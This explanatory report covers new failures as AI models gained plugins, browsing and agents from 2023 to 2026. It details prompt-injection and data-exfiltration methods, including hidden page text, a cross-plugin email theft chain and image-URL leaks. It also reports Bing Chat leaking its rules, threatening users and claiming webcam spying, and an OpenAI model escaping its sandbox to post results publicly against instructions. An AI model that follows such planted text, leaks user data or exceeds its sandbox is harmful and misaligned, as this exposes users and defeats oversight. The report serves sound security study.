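# New failures observed as frontier models gained plugins, browsing, code execution and computer use, 2023–2026

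## What does it mean to give a model tools, and when was each one added?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people exchange messages with such a model on a chat page, where a bad reply did harm only if somebody believed it or acted on it. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and others connected such models to search engines, code interpreters, email accounts, desktops and web browsers. A wrong output could then send a message, delete a file or spend money, and a stranger could influence that output by writing something on a page the model would later read.

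### From text to action

Whatever a model takes into account when it replies has to be in its context window. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message so far, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools have returned. Anthropic's larger models can take in up to a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. The model receives all of this as one sequence. Labels within the sequence mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but how much weight the model gives them depends on its training.

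A tool call is a piece of model output that software carries out as an action. The developer tells the model each tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes. When the model outputs a request in the matching format, the developer's software performs the operation and returns the result in a new message in the user's role, marked as tool output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software then sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, refuses, or reaches a length limit. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the cycle on its own servers, so several searches can take place before the developer's application receives anything.

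A model in such a cycle is an agent. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a meaning he settled on after collecting 211 definitions from his readers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers 116 papers, has further requirements, including plans and a state that lasts over many turns. The difference matters little for a quick web search but a good deal for an agent with long-term memory, which an attacker can corrupt in one session and exploit weeks later.

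Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a conference web page and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant has two tools, one that fetches pages and one that sends email.

1. The software assembles the context: the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the two tools, and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a request to fetch the page. The software fetches it and adds the page's text to the context.
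3. The model outputs a request to send an email, with recipient, subject and body filled in.
4. The software sends the email and adds a note that the sending succeeded.
5. The model outputs a short closing reply with no request in it, and the loop stops.

Outside text enters at step 2, so anyone who wrote the page or could comment on it can put words in the same context window as the user's. The model's action goes out at step 4 and cannot be recalled. If the page contained a line asking AI assistants to copy the user's recent messages to another address, every step would run as before, but with different inputs at step 3. The mail service would receive a valid request from the user's own account, with no record of whether the recipient came from the user or from the page. Security engineers would call the model a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that somebody has tricked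 into using it on their behalf.

A developer can screen the page before the model reads it, or ask the user to approve the email before it goes out (a confirmation). Guarding only the email tool is not enough, because fetching a page sends an address to a server, and a model that writes private text into that address discloses it to whoever runs the site.

### Access and capability

Connecting a tool changes what a system can do without necessarily changing the model. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the London testing organisation Apollo Research, uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities, such as internet access, through which a system can influence the world. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do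 now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain for itself. In the paper's example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could go to a calculator page and get the sum.

On this account, a new affordance leaves absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarges the other two sets. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a proposal to widen a system's access should undergo an audit, even if the developer has done no new training.

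In practice, developers often train a model to use a tool before giving it access. Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own formats for shell commands, file editing and desktop control. OpenAI did something similar for Operator, a 2025 agent that uses a web browser through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. A model can also be given access through an interface it handles badly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded in 86% in its own version of the test. Operator had to read long random strings off the screen and often misread them.

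### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that text given to a language model to process could override the model's instructions. He asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a line into French. The line told the model to ignore the request and output a taunt, and it did, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. On 12 September Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a command into a form field and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately. Willison hoped language models could do the same, but by April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time.

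Goodside's example is direct injection, in which the attacker types hostile text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or the description of a tool. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed ways of delivering the text. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, or place a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They consider a model that processes retrieved text to be in much the same position as a computer that runs unknown code.

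Indirect injection is more serious than direct injection because it has a different victim. Someone who injects text directly is usually the one who sees the product misbehave. An indirect attack targets an ordinary user who has done nothing unusual, and *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) lists theft of that user's private information among the likely results.

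### Seven kinds of failure

The failures of these years fall into seven classes, and one incident often belongs to several. The others frequently begin when a model follows instructions it finds in content. Greshake and colleagues found that text hidden from the reader of a web page could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, when a user had the page open beside it. An attacker with that much influence may get the model to leak private data, and the same paper lists credentials, personal details and chat histories as targets. A model can also leak data with no attacker present, by sending the right document to the wrong person.

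Models can also make unwanted or destructive mistakes without encountering hostile text. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI tested it on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a food order with the wrong item and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A sample of 100 gives only a rough error rate, but it shows that the harm can be mundane.

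An agent that can execute commands may run an attacker's code, which can do the same damage as any other malware on that machine. The tool itself may also be malicious. Chu describes a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software, and hides instructions in the tools' descriptions. Those descriptions enter the model's context window before it calls any tool.

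A model can behave unstably towards users without taking any action outside the conversation. Soon after its launch, Bing Chat produced unsettling replies that no attacker had prompted, and Microsoft limited the length of its conversations.

The seventh class, acting outside the task, covers agents that pursue their goals by means the user did not allow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own testing. Staff had told a model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The benchmark's instructions asked for a GitHub submission, so this was also a case of following instructions found in content, though nobody had planted them maliciously.

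OpenAI's Operator card sorts harm by where it starts. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be adversarial. These categories are useful for choosing defences, with refusals for the user's requests, confirmations for the model's mistakes and monitoring for the website's text. They don't match the seven classes exactly. Deliberate misuse by the user falls outside the seven, since the system then does what its user wanted. OpenAI wrote the card for an agent that worked in a browser, and its categories have no obvious place for a hostile tool. A mistaken grocery order and an hour's search for a way out of a sandbox would also both count as model mistakes.

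### What counts as the first time

A failure can be dated from when someone first predicts it, when a researcher first demonstrates it on a working system, or when it first happens to a real user. These dates can be close together. Goodside demonstrated direct prompt injection, and within days strangers were hijacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply automatically to posts about remote work. They got it to disclose its instructions and to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database's *Report 2093* records the episode.

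Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications of their own. They also predicted, without showing it on a commercial product, that personal assistants able to read and send email would follow instructions in hostile messages. Their paper first appeared in February 2023, but the version that discusses GPT-4 and ChatGPT plugins must be later, since OpenAI announced both in March.

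Each sense supports a different conclusion. A demonstration in a researcher's own account proves that an attack works, but not that criminals use it. The 13 Operator errors belong with these demonstrations because OpenAI found them in a trial before launch. Real incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them, and the victim of a well-hidden leak may not. OpenAI's sandbox case began as an internal evaluation, but it counts as a real incident because the model's submission reached a public competition, and other entrants used the same method both before and after OpenAI withdrew the submission.

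### The launches

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI in steps, so that developers can find and correct failures while they are small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune covered in March 2025, bases the policy on a view of AI progress as continuous, in which developers learn something about the next system from each one they build. The single-shot premise is the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try at making a sufficiently powerful AI reliably pursue what they intend, with no chance to learn from failure. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) says good testing could change this by catching badly aligned systems before release, which would allow several tries.

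Companies often opened a feature to a few testers well before the public had it. ChatGPT's code interpreter was part of the plugin test of March 2023 and reached paying subscribers in July. Operator began in January 2025 as a preview for a small group. Anthropic (2025) announced its memory tool to developers, not the general public, on 29 September 2025. On 22 October, Willison (2025) was already discussing the launch of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. The last system in the sequence had no public launch. OpenAI gave some of its staff access, paused it after the failures, and restored it with new safeguards.

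| First available | System | Access it added |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Live web search and, in the Edge browser, the page the user has open |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI), limited test | Outside services, a web browser and a code interpreter |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT, an open-source wrapper | An unattended loop in which the model sets its own next steps |
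| July 2023 | Code Interpreter (OpenAI), paying subscribers | Running code on files the user uploads |
| September 2023 | Bard Extensions (Google) | The user's Gmail, Docs and Drive |
| November 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, general release to businesses | A company's email, documents and chats |
| February 2024 | ChatGPT memory (OpenAI), first tests | Notes about the user that last between conversations |
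| October 2024 | Claude computer use (Anthropic), public test | A desktop's screen, mouse and keyboard |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | One standard connection to outside tools and data |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI), research preview | A remote browser in which the model clicks and types |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic), research preview | Commands and files on a programmer's own machine |
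| July 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) | The user's own browser, with its logged-in accounts |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | A remote browser and a command line in one agent |
| September 2025 | Memory tool (Anthropic) | Files in which an agent keeps notes between sessions |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | A browser with ChatGPT and its agent built in |
| By July 2026 | Long-horizon model (OpenAI), internal use only | Autonomous work lasting hours, days or weeks |

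## What went wrong when Bing Chat could search the web?

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. The product combined the company's search engine with a chatbot that could run searches and write an answer from the results. The chatbot was built on an OpenAI model that Microsoft later identified as GPT-4. Over the next ten days it disclosed its hidden instructions, threatened a student by name and declared its love for a newspaper columnist. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. Search explains part of the chatbot's behavior, mainly how it reacted to particular people and to news about itself.

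### The first ten days

The launch demonstration already contained errors, even though the model had access to search results. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reported that Dmitri Brereton checked the examples and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. The chatbot also gave the earnings per share of Gap's competitor Lululemon as $1.65, when the correct figure was $2.00.

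On 8 February Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions with a direct prompt injection, telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and asking what was written at the start of the document. According to Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023), the chatbot began its reply with a refusal but then printed the text. The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney, forbade it to disclose that name and called its rules "confidential and permanent". Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained them on 9 February by posing as an OpenAI developer. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI provides prompt secrets following simple hack* (2023) treats his result as evidence that the model had not made up the text it gave Liu. Microsoft seemed to have blocked the disclosure by 10 February, though Liu suspected that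 other methods would still work.

The leak did not depend on search, and von Hagen's prompt told the chatbot not to search. But the leak put the rules on the public web, along with the names of the two people who exposed them.

On 12 February 2023 a Reddit user asked Bing Chat where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had opened in December 2022, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet. It first gave the current date correctly, then insisted that the year was 2022 when the user pointed out the contradiction. Its replies became ruder as the user kept correcting it, and the last one came with a button the user could click to apologise.

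On 13 February another Reddit user reported that the chatbot turned hostile when asked to look up articles about Liu's attack. The user had been showing it coverage from the technology site Ars Technica, which confirmed the behaviour the next day. When a reporter at Tom's Hardware tried something similar, the chatbot called the Ars Technica article, which was accurate, a hoax by someone who wanted to harm it or its service. On 14 February Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the rules were genuine and, according to BGR, described them as part of an evolving list of controls.

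That same day von Hagen posted a new exchange. He had given Bing Chat his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. Bing Chat called him a potential threat, said its rules were more important, and promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first". It then warned that it would report any further hacking to the authorities.

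On 16 February, the New York Times published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Roose's column about his two-hour conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It also said that it wanted to be free of its rules and that, if it could indulge its darkest desires, it would hack computers and spread propaganda. Roose pointed out that it could only talk about such things. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that in the same week it also claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly could not do.

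### Reading about itself

Bing Chat had no memory between conversations. When one user asked it to recall an earlier session, it replied that it could, then displayed an empty box. Von Hagen's exchange of 14 February therefore began with no record of what he had done on the 9th. The interface displayed two searches before the reply, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat". The results went into the context window, and the reply listed his university, his 503 Twitter followers and his recent tweet about the rules.

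By that point the context window held the instructions describing the rules as confidential, a search result in which this person had published them, and a request that the model choose between the rules and his safety. It is easy to see why the model would treat him as an adversary. This could have happened without Microsoft changing the model between the 9th and the 14th. The web had acted as a memory of the earlier conversation, and anyone who posted a screenshot or wrote an article about it added to that memory.

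*Bing Unbound*, a round-up by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same pattern with other users, whom the chatbot threatened after finding tweets about their attempts to probe it. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, published by Futurism, reports that the chatbot attacked Benj Edwards of Ars Technica when given his article about its hostile reaction to the site's earlier coverage. When another user gave the chatbot a link to Willison's post on the affair, it dismissed the post as fiction that Willison had written for entertainment.

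Nobody had written these pages to manipulate Bing Chat, and they were mostly accurate. Search also brought in text that was false but not malicious. On 23 March Willison (2023) noted that Bing Chat would confirm that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. It cited a news article about a tweet containing Bard's own false answer that it had been shut down, which was based on a joke in an online forum. Bing Chat repeated that answer as fact, although the article had reported it as a mistake.

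### Complaints before the launch

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Public tests within Bing followed in a few countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), which cites reporting by The Verge.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted an exchange with Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot became rude after she compared it to a robot called Sophia. When she said she might report it, it told her that nobody would listen and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". In the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those Roose and others received.

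Another tester wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The company's representative there did not seem to know which product the complaint was about. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year without such complaints. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

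A few forum posts cannot show how common the behaviour was, but they do count against the view of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta had found the problem in a public test and reported it on Microsoft's own website about eleven weeks before the launch. The limited release had exposed the failure, but nobody at Microsoft who could act on the complaint appears to have read it.

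### What search does not explain

The chatbot could become hostile without search results about itself or the user, though such results could give it a target and a grievance. When Gupta talked to it in November 2022, there was no leak for it to read about, yet its replies were as belligerent as those of the following February. The Avatar dispute was about a film and a date, and the chatbot's reputation did not come up.

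Microsoft blamed long conversations. On 21 February Jordi Ribas, the vice-president responsible for search, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead it to answer "in a tone that we did not intend". Willison suggested that the original instructions might drop out of the context window as a conversation grew. Greshake and colleagues, who ran their own tests of Bing Chat, raise another possibility, that the model's earlier replies stay in the window and steer its later ones. Either explanation would be consistent with Roose's two-hour conversation.

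Conversation length is a poor explanation for von Hagen's exchange. Bing's reply to him opened with "this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation, so this was probably the first turn. The reply also paraphrased several of the other rules, including a ban on creative writing about influential politicians, so the instructions were evidently still in the context window.

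The hidden instructions may have contributed. One asked for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and Willison wondered whether that line explained much of the behaviour. Users also steered the chatbot. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, where an actor accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. On this reading, the chatbot played a character set by its instructions and followed the plot that Roose's questions suggested. Von Hagen's question, which asked it to choose between its rules and his safety, was leading in much the same way. The comparison explains less about the Avatar dispute, in which the user mostly kept stating the correct year.

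Training is the other possible cause. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the replies that human judges prefer. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions. The writer Gwern, commenting on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that its developers had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues. He thought that this, together with unpredictable web results in the prompt, explained everything seen so far. Gwern later declared the point about training confirmed, but Microsoft's own statements that month were about long sessions.

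ChatGPT had been public since the end of November without producing anything comparable, which gives the training theory some support. But ChatGPT could not search, and it had different instructions and a different underlying model, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Running Bing Chat's model with the same instructions and search turned off would do so, but only Microsoft could run that test. Outsiders couldn't reliably reproduce each other's results. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried the prompts from other people's screenshots without success and wondered whether Microsoft was updating the system. He finally got the behaviour by following up on von Hagen's tweet about the threat.

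Search gave the chatbot von Hagen's details and the news of the leak, since a fresh conversation contained neither. The chatbot's tone probably came from a mixture of training, instructions and the user's own messages, with length making it worse in sessions like Roose's. How much each contributed is unknown. It is also unknown which model was behind Gupta's exchange, because Microsoft referred to "earlier models" in India but had also begun testing an early GPT-4 there in the winter of 2022.

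### What Microsoft changed

Dazed reported that Microsoft, in a blog post about the first week, admitted the chatbot did poorly when people used it for things other than searching, such as what the company called social entertainment. Microsoft made the main change on 17 February, ten days after launch, when it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day. The chatbot now answered questions about itself with a stock reply declining to continue.

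The company soon began to relax the caps. 3DTested's *Bing Chatbot Names Foes, Threatens Harm and Lawsuits*, a copy of the Tom's Hardware article, gives the limit as six questions per chat in an update of 22 February. By 2 June the limit was 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day. Some users had complained that the restrictions made the product useless.

The cap and the refusal to discuss Bing took effect together, so a later decline in alarming screenshots would not show which one had worked. The refusal dealt more directly with the von Hagen type of failure because it closed off the subject that had provoked it. Neither measure removed the behaviour from the model. In February 2024, users with specially designed prompts again got threats from the chatbot, which Microsoft had renamed Copilot. Microsoft attributed the threats to deliberate attempts to bypass its filters.

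### Instructions planted on purpose

Greshake and colleagues cite the hostile replies of February as a case in which retrieved text had accidentally changed a chatbot's behaviour. To learn what an attacker could do deliberately, they tested Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and their own test applications, whose search, email and memory tools returned prepared content.

The researchers tested Bing Chat through the sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They put instructions in code comments, which a browser doesn't display, on web pages stored on their own computers, and then played the part of the user. This kept hostile text off the public web, but it also meant they did not test attacks in which a search turns up an attacker's page.

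| Attacker's aim | Tested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the user's name | Bing Chat, test application | The chatbot drew out personal details and offered a link that would pass them on |
| Steal a login | Bing Chat | It announced a gift card and urged the user to verify an account |
| Distort answers | Bing Chat | It denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and disparaged The New York Times when asked about the paper |
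| Disable the service | Bing Chat | It often timed out, or searched for garbled terms and sometimes invented an answer |
| Spread by email | Test application | It sent the hostile instructions on to the user's contacts |
| Survive into a new session | Test application | It saved the instructions to memory and followed them again after a reset |
| Take remote control | Test application | It fetched fresh instructions from a mock server |
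| Corrupt code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | It worked in small examples and much less well inside larger programs |

In the test aimed at getting the user's name, one of the team asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the person's plans for tomorrow and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community. The address ended with a scrambled form of the name, so clicking the link would have sent the name to the site's owner. The planted text had instructed the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but it did not mention journalism, secret communities or any particular technique.

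Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a prompt designed to defeat its restrictions, but it followed the same kind of text when that text came from a web page. In most cases it kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Capping the number of turns does little to prevent this, since the model reads the page before it gives its first answer.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure success rates. They report that the attacks were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill they needed. Nobody tested whether real users would have believed the chatbot, and some of its false claims were blatant. The email and memory attacks ran on mock tools because the team had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

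The team reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. They considered defences, such as stripping instructions out of retrieved text or having a second model watch for attacks, and found a weakness in each. For example, a filter simple enough to be safe from injection might not recognise encoded instructions. In one test, Bing Chat decoded and followed a planted prompt written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters.

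Hidden text soon worked on the public web as well. In April 2023 Cristiano Giardina put up a page called Bring Sydney Back that contained a message in invisible type. When visitors opened the page in Edge and started the sidebar, the chatbot answered as Sydney, more than two months after Microsoft had imposed its limits.

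## What went wrong when ChatGPT gained plugins, browsing and code execution?

Greshake and colleagues tried their email attacks on mock tools because they had no access to ChatGPT's plugins. OpenAI began giving plugins to all paying subscribers on 12 May 2023. By 19 May a security researcher had shown that a web page could make ChatGPT read an email in a Gmail account and send a summary of it to a stranger.

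A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service, such as Expedia, a travel site, or Zapier, which automates tasks across a user's other accounts. The plugin's developer wrote one description of the service for people and another for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, the second description went into the context window, and the model used it to decide when to call the service. Several plugins could be on at once, and their output all went into the same window. Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023) reported that more than 70 plugins were available in May.

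### What OpenAI expected

In its March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI warned that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and could help people defraud or mislead others. Its staff and outside testers had already found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was using these findings to design safeguards and decide how gradually to widen access.

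Three weeks before the announcement, Willison (2023) had also warned that having chatbots read text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". In April, experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI told the Financial Times (2023) that they were concerned about connecting models to outside sources through plugins. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before the launch.

OpenAI described limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could only make GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. Its code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox with no internet access. The company also published code for a retrieval plugin that searched a user's files, notes and emails. It reasoned that this plugin had no external effects, so the main risks were privacy and permission. That holds only when the retrieval plugin is used alone, because the model can pass the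 retrieved text to another plugin if one is on.

### From a web page to an inbox

On 15 May, Willison (2023) described the first attack he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT plugin, in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. Somebody had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, and the instructions took effect when a user asked the VoxScript plugin to summarise the video. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the transcript trick himself, considered most such examples harmless and amusing.

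Rehberger then found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call a second plugin. He had ChatGPT read a page through WebPilot, a plugin that fetches and summarises pages, and ChatGPT went on to search for flights through Expedia because the page told it to. That wasted some time but did no other harm, so he looked for a plugin with more authority. Zapier's could read a user's email. On his blog, in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, he described the attack that followed:

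1. The user has switched on WebPilot and Zapier, has given Zapier access to Gmail, and asks ChatGPT to look at a web page.
2. WebPilot fetches the page. Its text, including the attacker's instructions, enters the context window.
3. ChatGPT follows the instructions and asks Zapier for the latest email. Zapier returns it.
4. ChatGPT condenses the email and adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's site.
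5. ChatGPT asks WebPilot to load that address. The attacker's server receives the request, with the summary inside it.

ChatGPT was the confused deputy here, and both plugins worked normally. Rehberger called the pattern cross-plugin request forgery, after an older web attack in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site.

Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins. ChatGPT announced its plan in the chat, including the length of the summary, before carrying it out. A user who was watching could have noticed but would have had little time to stop it.

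A Tom's Hardware reporter independently reproduced the simpler version for *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added a line about flights from Seattle to Hawaii to a copy of one of the site's articles, then asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, but it also told him that he had mentioned a trip and launched Expedia without asking. Expedia recommended three flights but did not book one.

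The reporter also tried a tool by Kai Greshake that hides praise for a job applicant in a PDF CV, in type too small and faint for a person to see. ChatGPT read the file through another plugin and said the candidate seemed a strong hire. It attributed the praise to a recruiter's note in the document, so it may have treated the hidden text as evidence rather than as a command.

Tom's Hardware estimated that ChatGPT followed planted instructions half the time or less, but this was a reporter's impression from a few trials. The article added that even a one-in-ten success rate would be enough for a criminal who could reach many users.

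### Asking the user first

Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm each request on its own website while logged in. The login matters because ChatGPT could open links itself, so the attacker's page could have told it to follow an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. On OpenAI's forum, a plugin developer named Saif complained in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery* that Zapier's approvals made the product worse to use, and asked whether there was a middle way.

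OpenAI said it would reject any plugin from its store that acted without the user's approval, but Rehberger found that it did not enforce this rule consistently. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. He sampled a few of these over several weeks and found more that a hostile page could control. Some exposed personal information, and others let the attacker run code on remote machines.

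One plugin, Chat with Code, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, where programmers store their code. Rehberger showed that a web page could use it to make all of a user's private code public. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems and received little response, and some plugin developers he wrote to never answered.

A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (a note about a software project) on GitHub without being asked, apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code plugin and a page-reading plugin were on. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Rehberger's attack had relied on the same fault, which he had demonstrated publicly before the Reddit post. Other plugins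 with the fault stayed in the store.

Even if OpenAI had fully enforced its requirements, they would not have covered Rehberger's email attack. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) describes a requirement that developers build confirmation into requests that might alter a user's data. The attack altered no data, and its harm came from reading a message and then fetching a web address.

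In the older web attack, a hostile page can make a browser send a command to a bank's website, but the browser normally keeps the page from seeing the bank's reply. With ChatGPT, the reply goes into the context window of a model that is already following the attacker's instructions. An attacker can therefore steal data through a read-only plugin, provided the model has some way of sending the data out.

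### Images and links that leak data

Even before it had plugins, ChatGPT could leak part of a conversation to an outside server. Its replies can include images, which the model inserts by writing the image's web address in Markdown notation. The user's browser requests the image from the server named in the address as soon as the reply appears. If the model has written part of the conversation into the address, the server's owner receives it. The image can be a single transparent pixel.

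Roman Samoilenko found the image-display flaw at the end of March 2023. His attack, which Willison described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, used a website that altered the text visitors copied from it, so that they pasted hostile instructions into ChatGPT without noticing. Rehberger found the flaw independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. In his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, he wrote that he had warned the company that plugins would let attackers exploit the flaw remotely. OpenAI told him that the image display was a feature and that it planned no change.

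A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. When the Tom's Hardware reporter tried both, ChatGPT refused to insert the image, calling it unsafe, but added the attacker's link to the end of that answer and the ones after it. The refusal was not reliable protection, because Rehberger still got ChatGPT to leak data through images that September. He also noticed that the model hesitated when he described the task one way but accepted it when he described it another way.

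A web address can hold only a limited amount of text. In Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger got round this limit by combining the image leak with plugins that create documents, diagrams or videos. The planted instructions made ChatGPT save the whole conversation using one of these plugins, which stored the file online and returned a link. ChatGPT then leaked the link through an image, so the attacker could open the file. One plugin produced a video with the conversation in its subtitles. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated reply.

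By then a fix had become harder. The change would have been simple in April, but plugins had since come to rely on ChatGPT loading images from anywhere, as Embrace the Red observed in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. In December 2023, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web page check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this an odd choice, since the company could have blocked all images from outside sites.

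Rehberger tested the check in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He made a separate image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed. That let him leak the word "hi" one letter at a time, which was slow and easier to notice than the original attack. The iPhone app lacked the check because OpenAI had put it in the web page and would have to add it to each app.

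Versions of the problem persisted into 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that researchers at Permiso Security had found ChatGPT loading images from pages it had just summarised. In their scenario, this revealed the user's internet address and some browser details, much less than the contents of a conversation. PromptArmor, another security company, found the image leak in the page where developers review logs of their own AI applications. Opening a flagged conversation there could send a customer's data to an attacker, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw. Attacks on ChatGPT's later email connectors could send data out through OpenAI's own servers without an image.

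### Plugins that steered the model

Outsiders used the plugins in these attacks, but a plugin's developer could also influence ChatGPT directly, through a description written for the model that users did not normally see. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, and a few later ones, until the end of July. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, then installed those that looked capable of an attack and tried the relevant feature.

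| What a plugin could help someone do | Plugins found |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for instance through slanted recommendations | 37 |
| Collect more of a user's data than it needs | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on some topic | 14 |
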